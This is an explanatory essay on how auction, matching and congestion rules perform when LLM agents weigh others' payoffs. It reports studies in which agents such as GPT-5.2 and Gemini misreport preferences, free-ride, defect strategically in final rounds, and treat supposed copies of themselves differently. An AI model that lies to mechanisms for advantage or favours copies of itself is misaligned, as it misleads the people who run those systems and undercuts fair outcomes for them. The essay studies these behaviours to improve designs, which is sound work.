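### Honesty in matching markets

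An agent with an α near zero should respond to incentives much as a selfish person would, if it understands the rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tests this in markets where five proposers, such as job seekers, pair up with five partners, such as companies. It uses GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents and runs each version of the market 100 times. In some versions, the agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, each proposer submits a ranking of partners, and a fixed rule makes the matches. Every agent knows everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

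One aim of such a rule is *stability*, meaning that no two agents would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. *Deferred acceptance* guarantees stability if everyone is honest. Each proposer applies to its favourite partner, each partner provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest, and rejected proposers apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. With this rule, at least 86 percent of matchings were stable in every version. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, at most 60 percent were. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few easy markets they did as well as deferred acceptance.

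The researchers also compared how often agents and people reported their true rankings.

| Rule | Can lying pay? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows use the same preferences and instructions, while the people in the last row had different instructions. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance removes applications that block another proposer without helping the one who made them. This gets some proposers better matches, but it can also let a proposer gain by lying. Yet people were more honest under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, where lying never helps a proposer. The agents were less honest under it, as theory predicts for selfish players.

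The agents departed from the theory under *top trading cycles*. Under this rule, each proposer points to its favourite partner and each partner points to its favourite proposer. Whenever the pointers form a closed loop, every proposer in the loop gets the partner it points to. Lying never helps under this rule either, so the agents should have been more honest than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. GPT-5.2 usually was, but Gemini was usually less honest, and its rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70 and 90 percent.

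Some of the lies were mistakes. Under the Boston mechanism, which makes every acceptance final immediately and so rewards strategic applications, agents lied often and usually got partners they liked at least as much as those they would have got by telling the truth. But lying often left agents with worse partners under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. A designer who sees a false report therefore can't conclude that the agent has found a weakness in the rule.

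The agents may also have been honest partly because they recognized the mechanism, deferred acceptance. In their reasoning, they sometimes named it and its best strategy, although neither was in the prompts. Models were presumably trained on textbooks that describe deferred acceptance, and they might be less reliably honest under a rule that nobody has written about.

### Bidding and bargaining

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested the second-price auction, in which a selfish agent always does best by bidding its true value. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. In 30 auctions, the agent that valued it at 90 bid exactly 90 every time when it ran on Llama 4 Scout, but only once when it ran on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

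The right bidder won every auction with both models, so checking only the winners would have missed the difference. But this result depended on the gap between 65 and 90. A bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 to a rival bid of 80, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss against a rival bid of 95. Since the smaller model bid both too low and too high, its bids look more like noise than strategy.

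Albayaydh and Zhao also had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the reverse values. The agents get 200 each if each takes all of the good it values more, but only 150 each if they split both goods evenly. In free conversation, agreements averaged about 75 percent of the highest possible combined value with both models, the same as an even split. When agents had to make formal offers and software checked their messages, the average was 78 percent for the smaller model and 83 percent for the larger.

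Neither a selfish agent nor an impartial one should settle for an even split here, because both would gain from the trade. The shortfall therefore indicates that the agents failed to find the better deal, and we can infer little about α from it. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may well find that deal.

### Free-riding and reasoning

In a *public goods game*, players pay into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among them. A free-rider takes a share without paying. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven models played 15 rounds of such a game. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often free-rode, while the other models mostly cooperated.

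This suggested that reasoning itself makes models selfish, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* later reported that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason first. The estimates for GPT-4o and the four newer models fit this pattern too. Perhaps developers now train all their models in ways that favour calculation, or perhaps newer models more easily recognise a textbook dilemma and give the textbook answer. If the second explanation is right, they might be less selfish in dilemmas that are harder to recognise.

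Contributions over many rounds are also weaker evidence of concern for others than they seem. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) gave two models 10 points in each of 20 rounds and multiplied the pot by 1.6. A player loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, and the other player gains 0.8, so in a single round an agent should contribute if its α is above 1/4. But over 20 rounds, a selfish agent may also contribute in the hope that the other will do the same. This motive is absent in the last round, and in one set of games Llama 4 Maverick always defected then, whatever its instructions. Its earlier contributions were therefore probably strategic.

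### Do agents favour copies of themselves?

Researchers had already found that models rate their own summaries above those of others. Long and Teplica tested whether models would also cooperate more with themselves. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself, identified by name. In the two-player games, the opponent was always a different model, even when the player was told otherwise. They also told each player to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

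Naming the other player changed contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10, but not in a consistent direction. When both players had the collective instruction, GPT-4o contributed an average of 2.3 points less when told it was playing a copy of itself than when the other agent was unnamed. When both had the selfish instruction, it contributed 3.0 points more. Qwen3 also contributed less to its supposed copy under the collective instruction and more under the selfish one.

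Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. Most of the differences shrank to less than a point, and GPT-4o now tended to give its supposed copy less under almost every instruction. They also had four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play together with the collective instruction. The copies contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing with copies, whereas in the first two-player games Sonnet 4 had given its supposed copy less under the same instruction. These experiments don't support the idea that models give a fixed bonus to their own kind. A designer who expects copies to cooperate would have to test them under the prompts they will actually receive.

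### Is one number enough?

An estimate of α applies to a model together with its prompt, because the same model can behave as if it had very different values of α under different instructions. Huang and colleagues scored five models on how well they achieved the best result for the group in an extended prisoner's dilemma without contracts. The average score was 0 out of 100 when the prompt asked for selfishness, 9 with no such instruction, and over 99 when the prompt asked for the highest total.

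Irrelevant details also change how agents behave. In the matching experiment, describing the market as a job market instead of a school or nursery allocation lowered truth-telling by about four percentage points and efficiency by about seven, although the rules and preferences were the same. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a finding that four frontier models changed up to 22 percent of their moral judgments when the same considerations came in a different order.

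Researchers often measure generosity with the *dictator game*, where one player alone decides how to split a sum of money. The recipient cannot respond, so giving has no strategic purpose. But *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes to the prompt significantly affect a model's decisions. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts generous and selfish players using prompts that differ by only one word. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness made reasoning models give more, as it does with people, but the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

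The dictator game also shows a limit of α, because no value of α explains a deliberate choice to give away half of the $100. For each dollar it gives, the agent loses 1 and gains α, so it should keep everything if α is below 1 and give everything if α is above 1. At exactly 1, it doesn't care who gets the money. A dislike of inequality can explain an even split. Suppose an agent with an α of 0 also loses 0.6 for every dollar of difference between the two players. When it gives a dollar, it loses 1 but narrows the difference by $2, which is worth 1.2 to it, so it gives until both have $50. On the cluster, such an agent might give way to a user who has received few tokens but not to one who has received many, even if both would gain equally.

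Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate together the weights an agent gives to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Their model also allows for random choices, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action, since a low contribution could come from poor planning as easily as from selfishness. They gave three open-weight models 24 sets of priorities in words and had them play a public goods game and two other dilemmas against partners with known strategies.

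The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, but varied between models and games. The models also took 15 choice tests designed to measure preferences, ten established and five new. The results did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma had some predictive value in the others, so the models' behaviour did not depend only on the particular game. A designer who wants to know how agents will share a computing budget would probably learn more from watching them share something else than from a dictator game.

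The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes evaluating a list of agent properties and finding out which ones cause good or bad outcomes when agents interact. For the agents on the cluster, a useful list might include α under the exact prompt they will run with, how much α differs between Nadia and Omar, how strongly the agents dislike unequal shares, and how consistently they act on these preferences.

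## Why can rules built for selfish agents fail when agents care about others?

The proof that bidding one's true value is the best strategy in a second-price auction assumes that bidders don't care what anyone else pays. If bidders give even a tiny weight to a rival's payoff, the price can change completely.

### The loser sets the price

Two agents bid for a spare block of tokens. The block is worth 10 to the first agent's user and 14 to the second's. If both bid honestly, the second agent wins, pays the first agent's bid of 10, and gains 4. The first agent gets nothing, but as long as it bids below 14, it can change the price without losing anything itself.

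Suppose the first agent knows its rival's value and weights its rival's payoff by α. If it bids b and loses, it values the result at α × (14 − b).

| Loser's α towards the winner | Loser's best bid | Winner's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly below 0 | just under 14 | almost 0 | almost 14 |
| 0 | 10 (no reason to change it) | 4 | 10 |
| slightly above 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Only the sign of α matters here, so an α of 0.001 lowers the price as far as an α of 1 does. *Approaching Utopia* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2018) points out that infinitesimal spite is enough to eliminate the winner's profit, and that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism has the same weakness. When that mechanism chose between two plans for the cluster, Rosa lost the decision, but her value of 70 for plan B helped to set what Nadia and Viktor paid. Her agent could have changed their payments by misreporting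 that value, and Rosa would still have paid nothing. If it had reported 60, Nadia and Viktor would each have paid 10 less. If it had reported 74, Nadia would have paid 59 for a plan worth 60 to her, and Viktor 19 for a plan worth 20 to him.

A loser that doesn't know its rival's value has to be more careful, because a spiteful bid might win at a price above what the item is worth. Suppose an agent with value v knows only that its rival bids honestly and that the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Its best bid is then

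b = (v − 20α) / (1 − α),

or 0 if this is negative. With a v of 10, the agent bids 8.9 at α = 0.1 and 10.9 at α = −0.1. The size of α now matters, and small weights cause only small distortions.

But the item can now go to the bidder that values it less. If the agent with a value of 14 has an α of 1/2 towards its rival, it bids 8. A rival that honestly bids its value of 10 then wins, and the auction creates 10 units of value instead of 14. The agent wanted to spare its rival a high price, but its low bid reduced the total gain to the two bidders and the seller.

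### When agents count the seller too

In these examples the agent cares about the other bidder and ignores the seller. The seller loses whatever a low bid saves the winner, so an agent that gave the winner and the seller equal weight would gain nothing by moving the price.

This holds for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in general. Write W for the total value of the selected outcome to all the agents, and hᵢ for the highest total the others could have had without agent i. As with Nadia when the mechanism chose between the two plans, if the others report honestly, agent i's own payoff is W minus an amount that its report cannot change:

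uᵢ = W − hᵢ.

Payments only move money between the agents and the seller, so everyone's payoffs, including the seller's, add up to W. Everyone except agent i therefore gets W − uᵢ, which is hᵢ. An agent with weight α on all of them maximises

Vᵢ = uᵢ + α × hᵢ = W − (1 − α) × hᵢ.

Whatever its α, agent i therefore wants the outcome with the highest W, and it gets that outcome by reporting honestly. Its payment compensates the others, as a group, for everything it does to them, so caring more about them gives it no reason to act differently. Even a spiteful agent would report honestly if it were equally spiteful towards everyone, including the seller.

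Huang and colleagues prove more generally that an efficient equilibrium remains an equilibrium when agents put added weight on total welfare. At such an equilibrium, an agent cannot raise either its own payoff or total welfare by changing only its own choice, so it cannot raise any positively weighted sum of the two.

The guarantee is still weaker for agents who care about others. A selfish bidder does best by bidding honestly whatever the others do, but a caring bidder does best by bidding honestly only if the others are honest too. Suppose an agent with a value of 14 mistakenly bids 8. A selfish rival with a value of 10 should bid 10 and win. If the rival knows about the mistake and has an α above 1/3 towards everyone, it would rather bid below 8 and let the agent who values the item more win. A caring bidder therefore has to guess the others' true values, which the second-price auction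 was supposed to make unnecessary.

The damage in the auction therefore comes from partial concern, where agents care about some parties but not others. A designer could easily create it by accident, for example by telling an agent to be considerate towards the other researchers' agents. The agent would then care about the other bidders but not about whoever receives the payments. In a second-price auction, this could do more harm than telling the agent to be selfish.

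### Spiteful bidding in practice

In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, the telecoms group Cellcom paid 30 percent more than its rival Pelephone for an inferior bundle of frequencies. "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us," Cellcom's chief executive wrote that evening. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) also describes a 2012 Swiss auction in which Sunrise paid 34 percent more than Swisscom for an inferior bundle. These price gaps don't prove spite, since bidders may also misjudge what they need. A court also rejected Cellcom's complaint about the auction's design.

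Aradhye and colleagues point out that such bidders also compete outside the auction, so a company can benefit when a rival overpays. An AI agent may therefore bid as if its α were negative simply because it is loyal to a user who profits from a competitor's losses. Conversely, Bartling and Netzer (2014) note in *An Externality-Robust Auction* that a company with shares in a rival bidder has a reason to bid too low.

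Laboratory experiments offer better evidence, because the researchers choose what the item is worth to each bidder. Bartling and Netzer had people bid in 24 rounds of second-price auctions, with a new random opponent and a new value each round. On average, people bid about 10 percent above their values. Against a computer, whose losses presumably didn't matter to them, they overbid by only about 4 percent. In another auction format, where bidders could not affect each other's payoffs by departing from honest bids, average overbidding was indistinguishable from zero.

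Spite towards the opponent thus probably explains more than half of the overbidding, while the rest must have another cause, such as confusion or a wish to win. Very little spite is needed to produce overbidding on this scale. With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, as in this experiment, a version of the formula above gives average overbidding of 6 percent at an α of only about −0.06. The formula also implies that a bidder overbids more when its rival is likely to have a much higher value, because the overbid is then less likely to win. This matches an experiment by Cooper and Fang, quoted by Fiat and colleagues, in which large overbids were more common when bidders believed their rivals had much higher values.

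A seller may have little reason to discourage spiteful bidding. According to the survey of earlier work in *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012), moderately spiteful bidders pay more on average in a second-price auction than in a first-price one, where the winner pays its own bid. Under standard assumptions, selfish bidders would pay the same on average in both. An operator who sees revenue rise might conclude that the auction is working well, even though bidders are hurting one another.

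Designers could run Bartling and Netzer's comparison on language-model agents by telling them, in half of the auctions, that a random number generator produces the rival bid. The designers would need to check the losing bids as well as the winning ones, because a loser's spite or goodwill affects only the price.

### Threats that altruists won't carry out

Many rules rely on threats. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayals. Concern for others can therefore do harm even when it extends to everyone.

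If the same two selfish agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they can cooperate by using a strategy called *grim trigger*, in which both cooperate until someone defects and then both defect forever. This works if they are patient enough, which here means that δ, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, is at least 1/2.

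Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyse the same game with all payoffs doubled, which changes none of the thresholds. As α rises from 0 to 1/4, the required δ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because altruists are less tempted to defect. Once α exceeds 1/4, grim trigger fails however patient the agents are, because each agent would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return. It would not carry out the threat, and the other agent knows this. When α is at least 2/3, the agents cooperate without any threat.

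However, Alger and Weibull considered only this punishment, and others work when α is between 1/4 and 2/3. After a defection, both agents could defect for one round and then return to cooperation, repeating the punishment round if either fails to defect. An altruist who would not punish forever may be willing to punish once if there is no other way back to cooperation. At α = 1/2, this sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/3. *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism* (Povey, 2010) opens with a quotation that makes the general point that the most efficient punishments combine a grim present with the prospect of something better.

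Another possible punishment is to make the defector cooperate from then on while its victim defects. Neither agent has a reason to depart from this punishment if α is between 1/4 and 2/3, and at α = 1/2 it sustains cooperation with a δ of only 1/5. But the victim prefers the punishment to mutual cooperation (at α = 1/2, it values the punishment at 5 per round and mutual cooperation at 4.5), so it has a reason to make false accusations. The punishment therefore needs a reliable record of who defected, such as the cluster's log of which agent cancelled which job.

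Altruism therefore rules out the simplest threat, though others can still work. Agents may not find a suitable replacement on their own, and some evidence suggests that people don't always manage it. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) cites studies of group lending, where borrowers are supposed to keep one another from defaulting. One study of Thailand linked altruism within groups to worse repayment. This evidence is only suggestive, since close-knit groups differ from others in many ways. In Nakao's model, cooperation can be hardest at moderate levels of altruism, but the model assumes that agents punish a betrayal only by going back to how they would act if there were only one round.

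A threat not to help can fail in the same way. Alger and Weibull describe an earlier finding that people save too little for old age if they expect altruists to support them, so everyone would be better off if the altruists could commit not to help. Viktor's agent might similarly use up its tokens early in the night if it expects Nadia's agent to share hers.

Povey observes that a fine also hurts an altruist less if other people receive the money. An agent with an α of 1/2 counts a fine of 10 as a loss of only 5 if the money goes to the other researchers. But the agent also counts half of the harm it would do, so it has less to gain from defecting. Defecting against a cooperator gains an agent 2 and costs the other 3. Deterring a selfish agent therefore takes a fine of more than 2, while deterring an agent with an α of 1/2 takes a fine of more than 1. Whenever an act costs others more than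 it gains the agent, the fine needed to deter it falls as α rises.

### Considerate agents in traffic

Researchers have also studied altruism in *congestion games*, where agents choose among roads, servers or other resources that become slower as more agents use them. They measure the result by the *price of anarchy*, the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is as good as possible.

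Two well-known results seem to contradict each other. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if every driver has an α of at least β, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β, so more altruism gives a better guarantee. But Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) found that the price of anarchy rises with altruism in a similar model. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, put both results in a single framework, which uses the same α as here. The table gives the bounds for delays that increase linearly with traffic.

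| α of every agent | Bound if each agent is negligibly small | Bound if each agent affects the delay noticeably |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.07 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The difference comes from the assumed size of the agents. Chen and Kempe model traffic as infinitely many tiny drivers, none of whom affects the delay alone, while in the model of Caragiannis and colleagues each agent is large enough to slow down the others by itself.

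*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example of how large agents can get stuck. Two agents each have a job that can run either on server 1 alone or on any two of servers 2, 3 and 4. With t jobs on a server, the cost to each job is t + 9 on server 1, t + 2.5 on server 2, and 2t + 1 on servers 3 and 4.

| Arrangement | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost | Total |
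|---|---|---|---|
| First on server 1, second on 3 and 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| First moves to 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Second then moves to 2 and 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

A selfish first agent would leave server 1 to lower its own cost by 1.5, the second would then move too, and both would end up in the best arrangement. An agent with an α above 0.75 stays on server 1 because moving would raise the other agent's cost by 2. Neither agent can lower the total cost by moving alone, so the two considerate agents remain in an arrangement with a total cost of 16 when they could have one with a total cost of 15.

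The best arrangement is still an equilibrium at every α from 0 to 1, as the theorem of Huang and colleagues implies, but altruism has added a worse equilibrium. Chen and colleagues explain that altruists accept more situations as stable because they refuse moves that would help themselves but hurt others. For the same reason, the best equilibrium may improve as altruism rises, even while the worst one gets worse. Under the usual assumptions about delays, drivers who each add a negligible amount of traffic cannot get stuck this way if they are fully impartial, because whenever a better traffic pattern exists, some small shift towards it lowers the total delay.

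Huang and colleagues note that these congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. That is true of the server example, where moving to servers 2 and 3 raises or lowers the total depending on what the other agent does. But designers of shared computing systems will often face this kind of problem. The four agents on the cluster are large, since each wants more than half of the token budget. If they get stuck, a message proposing that two of them move together would be enough, so the designer would not need to make them more selfish.

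Chen and colleagues were not aware of any systematic real-world study of whether altruism helps or hurts in such systems. The bounds describe the worst network for each α, so a rising bound doesn't mean altruism makes any particular network worse. If each job runs on just one machine and every agent can use any machine, the bound for large agents falls from 4/3 to 1 as fully altruistic agents replace selfish ones.

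Even when each agent has a negligible effect on its own, a mix of altruistic and selfish agents can do worse than selfish agents alone. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies networks where part of the traffic is fully altruistic and the rest is selfish. When delay increases linearly with traffic, the mixture can cause up to 1.5 times the total delay of entirely selfish traffic. The worst case occurs when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic.

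An example with three servers comes close to this limit. Considerate agents own half of a very large number of small jobs, and selfish agents own the other half. Both kinds of agent can use a shared server, where each job takes x seconds if x percent of all the jobs run there. The selfish agents can also use a private server where a job always takes 50 seconds, and the considerate agents can use a backup server where a job always takes 99 seconds.

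If the considerate agents were selfish too, their jobs would fill the shared server, the other agents' jobs would run on the private one, and every job would take 50 seconds. But a considerate agent sees that running its job on the shared server at this load takes 50 seconds and delays other jobs by another 50 in total, so it moves to the backup, where its job takes 99 seconds, to spare them. Selfish agents immediately take the free space, so the shared server remains as slow as before. The selfish agents' jobs still take 50 seconds, and the average across all jobs rises to 74.5. If all the agents were considerate, the average would be just under 50.

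This harm depends on who can use which server. Brown notes that adding altruists never increases total delay if all the routes run side by side and everyone can use all of them. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) cites a similar guarantee for some more complex networks where delay rises linearly with traffic. In the example, the selfish agents would fill any server space that the considerate ones freed up, so a designer would have to reserve that space for the jobs it was meant to help.

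## Can a rule work without knowing how much agents care about others?

A designer who knew every agent's α could adjust the rules to fit, but estimates of α are rough and change with the prompt, and agents on the same system may differ. The alternative is to find rules under which an agent does best by being honest, whatever weight it puts on others. Economists have designed several such rules and tested some of them in the laboratory.

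### A lie that costs almost nothing

Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, studied a seller who can produce any amount of a good for a single buyer. The buyer's value per unit and the seller's costs can each be high or low. A mechanism sets the quantity and price based on the value the buyer reports and the costs the seller reports.

The researchers first worked out which mechanism earns the seller the most if both traders are selfish. The seller would like to charge high-value buyers more, but these buyers can pretend to have a low value. The best mechanism therefore leaves them just enough profit to make them indifferent between telling the truth and understating their value, since leaving them more would reduce the seller's profit. For the experiment, the researchers changed the payoffs slightly so that these buyers earned 0.02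 less if they lied.

The table shows what a high-value buyer and a low-cost seller get under this mechanism and under a second one, which the researchers designed to keep working when agents care about others.

| Buyer's report | Buyer (selfish design) | Seller (selfish design) | Buyer (robust design) | Seller (robust design) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High value (true) | 3.99 | 6.65 | 3.43 | 5.33 |
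| Low value (false) | 3.97 | 5.52 | 3.41 | 5.33 |

Under the selfish design, a buyer can tell a lie that loses the buyer 0.02 and the seller, who is well ahead, 1.13. The lie narrows the gap between them by 1.11, so a buyer with even a slight dislike of inequality, who counts each unit of the gap as a loss of 0.02, prefers to lie. So does a spiteful buyer with an α of −0.02.

Students in Cologne played both versions, and the buyer and seller in each pair knew each other's value and costs. Under the selfish design, 8 of 63 high-value buyers understated their value to a low-cost seller, and 10 of 63 did so to a high-cost seller. Low-value buyers never lied, and sellers almost never did. Under the robust design, only 1 of 64 high-value buyers lied to a low-cost seller, and 2 of 64 lied to a high-cost seller.

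Carelessness cannot explain the difference when the seller's costs were low, because the lie cost the buyer 0.02 under both designs and only its effect on the seller differed.

### Why honesty survives

The robust mechanism is *externality-free*, which means no agent's report can change the payoff of another agent who reports honestly. In the table, the seller gets 5.33 whatever the buyer reports.

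If the others report honestly and the mechanism is externality-free, an agent cannot change their payoffs. It can only do better by raising its own payoff, so it reports honestly if a selfish agent would. This is true for any weight α it puts on the others' payoffs, positive or negative.

The argument also covers concerns that α can't describe. Bierbrauer and colleagues need only assume that an agent prefers more for itself when nobody else's payoff changes. An agent that loses 0.6 for every dollar of inequality satisfies this assumption, because each extra dollar it receives adds at most 0.6 to that loss. An agent instructed never to end up ahead of anyone might not satisfy it, since it could lie to reduce its own payoff.

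Honesty is the best choice only if the other agent is honest. If the seller misreports its costs, the buyer's report can affect the seller's payoff, so the buyer's concern for the seller matters again.

An externality-free mechanism doesn't solve the problem of noise. An agent that follows the logit rule with a β of 4 would understate its value 48 percent of the time under either design, because a payoff difference of 0.02 hardly affects its choice. A designer who expects noisy agents should both remove each agent's influence on the others and make honesty clearly more profitable.

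### When the protection is worth its price

The robust mechanism controlled the buyers' behaviour better but earned the seller slightly less. In a second experiment, on taxation, the robust rule performed better.

The tax experiment had one high-skilled and one low-skilled participant. The designer knew there was one of each, but not which was which. A scheme the economist Thomas Piketty proposed in 1993 makes each person's tax depend on what both people report about their skills. If both are honest, it achieves the highest possible total welfare, with a payoff of 3.08 for the high-skilled person and 3.98 for the low-skilled one. But the high-skilled person can pretend to have low skills, which lowers their own payoff by 0.02 and the other person's by 1.66. The robust alternative resembles an ordinary income tax, where each person's tax depends only on their own income.

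| Rule | Average result if everyone is honest | Share of tempted participants who lied | Actual average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, selfish design | 4.91 | 14% | 4.82 |
| Trade, externality-free | 4.77 | 2% | 4.77 |
| Taxation, selfish design | 7.06 | 17% | 6.78 |
| Taxation, externality-free | 6.98 | 3% | 6.93 |

The result is the seller's profit in trade and the pair's total welfare in taxation. The tempted participants are high-value buyers and high-skilled taxpayers.

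People lied about equally often in the two experiments, so the different verdicts come from the payoffs. A robust rule pays off when the share of liars exceeds

(what the robust rule gives up if everyone is honest) ÷ (what is lost if everyone who is tempted lies).

In the trade experiment, the robust rule gives up 0.14 in seller profit. If every high-value buyer lied under the selfish design, profit would fall by 0.37, from 4.91 to 4.54. The two rules would therefore break even if 38 percent of these buyers lied, but only 14 percent did. In the tax experiment, the robust rule gives up 0.08 in welfare and each lie lowers welfare by 1.68, so the break-even share is 5 percent. The difference in seller profits could easily be due to chance, but the welfare difference in taxation was statistically significant.

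A designer could do the same calculation for AI agents, but the share of liars may be harder to predict. Most of the newer models that Huang and colleagues tested behaved like selfish players, which suggests that few would lie. However, copies of one model under the same prompt tend to make similar choices, so if one agent lies, nearly all of them might.

Bierbrauer and colleagues also tried a compromise in the trade experiment. Since only high-value buyers had lied in noticeable numbers, they returned to the selfish design and changed only the seller's receipts, so that the buyer's report no longer affected the seller's profit. If everyone is selfish, this *locally* externality-free mechanism earns the seller as much as the original. In the laboratory it earned 4.90, significantly more than either of the other two mechanisms.

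The compromise has two drawbacks. In a single trade, the seller may receive more or less than the buyer pays, so somebody has to cover the difference, which is zero only on average. The designer also has to know which lies agents are tempted to tell. For AI agents, that would mean watching them use the original rule first, and probably again after each change of model.

### An auction that pays bidders to be honest

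Bartling and Netzer designed an externality-free auction to replace the second-price auction, where a loser can change what the winner pays. In their version, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Normally this would lead everyone to bid below their value, so every bidder also receives a bonus that depends only on its own bid, whether it wins or loses.

Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The bonus for a bid of b is then b × (b − 1) / 200. A bidder with a value of 80 has these options if its rival is honest:

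| Bid | Bonus | Average gain or loss from winning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17.7 | 11.9 | 29.6 |
| 80 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 90 | 40.05 | −8.95 | 31.1 |

An honest bidder makes nothing from winning, because it pays exactly what the item is worth to it. All its profit comes from the bonus, which no rival can change. Rivals therefore cannot affect its profit by overbidding out of spite or bidding low out of kindness.

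In this format, people did not overbid on average. The highest-value bidder won about 90 percent of the time, as in the second-price auction, but the seller's average revenue was 34.04, compared with 38.04. In theory, the two auctions earn the same from selfish bidders, but the second-price auction earned more because people overbid in it.

The designer must also know how likely each value is in order to set the bonuses. Unlike selfish bidders in a second-price auction, bidders do best by being honest only if they expect their rivals to be honest. This may be why individual bids varied more in the new auction, even though they were right on average.

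The seller can also lose money. Suppose 90 percent of bidders have a value of 1, and the rest are evenly split between values of 2 and 3. The bonus for a bid of 3 is then 1.85. If two bidders with a value of 3 meet, the seller collects 3 and pays out 3.70 in bonuses.

### Agents that return kindness and unkindness

So far, an agent's concern for another has been fixed in advance, but people also respond to how others treat them. *Mechanism Design and Intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) studies mechanisms for such *intention-based* preferences. In its model, an agent gains from being kind to someone who is kind to it and unkind to someone who is unkind to it. An agent is kind if it gives the other more than the midpoint between the most and the least it could reasonably have given.

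They show that even very weak preferences of this kind can disrupt a mechanism designed for selfish agents. In their example, a buyer values an item at 20 or 100, a seller's cost is 0 or 80, and all four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the value is 20 and the cost is 80. Achieving all the worthwhile trades requires a subsidy, as in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, and the smallest subsidy that suffices averages 5. The table shows a rule that needs only this subsidy, followed by a repaired version.

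| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Original rule: buyer pays | Original rule: seller gets | Repaired rule: buyer pays | Repaired rule: seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 60 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 (no trade) | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rule, a buyer with a value of 100 gains 40 on average, whether it is honest or claims a value of 20. But the lie reduces the seller's average gain by 10. By the model's standard, an honest seller is unkind, because it could have helped the buyer by always claiming a cost of 0 but chose the report that was best for itself. A buyer with any desire to return unkindness will therefore lie.

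Bierbrauer and Netzer fix this by guaranteeing every honest agent the payoff it would have had on average. A buyer with a value of 100 now always gains exactly 40, as does a seller with a cost of 0. The buyer can still lie without lowering its own payoff, but the lie no longer affects the seller, so wanting to help or hurt the seller gives the buyer no reason to lie. The same trades take place and the average subsidy is still 5, but instead of paying 5 every time, the operator may now have to pay 20 or may collect 20. The bonus auction follows the same principle, since 31.6 is what a bidder with a value of 80 would earn on average in an honest second-price auction.

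This method makes a rule robust without any loss on average because it requires honesty to be best only on average, given what agents believe about one another. In the trade experiment, Bierbrauer and colleagues required honesty to be best for a selfish trader even if the trader knew the other's value or cost. Under that stricter requirement, making a rule externality-free makes it perform worse.

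If the designer knows that no agent is selfish, reciprocity can be useful. The designer can add options that let each agent gain at the other's expense. When both agents decline these options, each has been kind to the other, and their wish to return that kindness can support efficient trades that selfish agents could not reach without a subsidy. The revelation principle fails here because a mechanism in which agents only make honest reports lacks these options, so agents can no longer show kindness by declining them.

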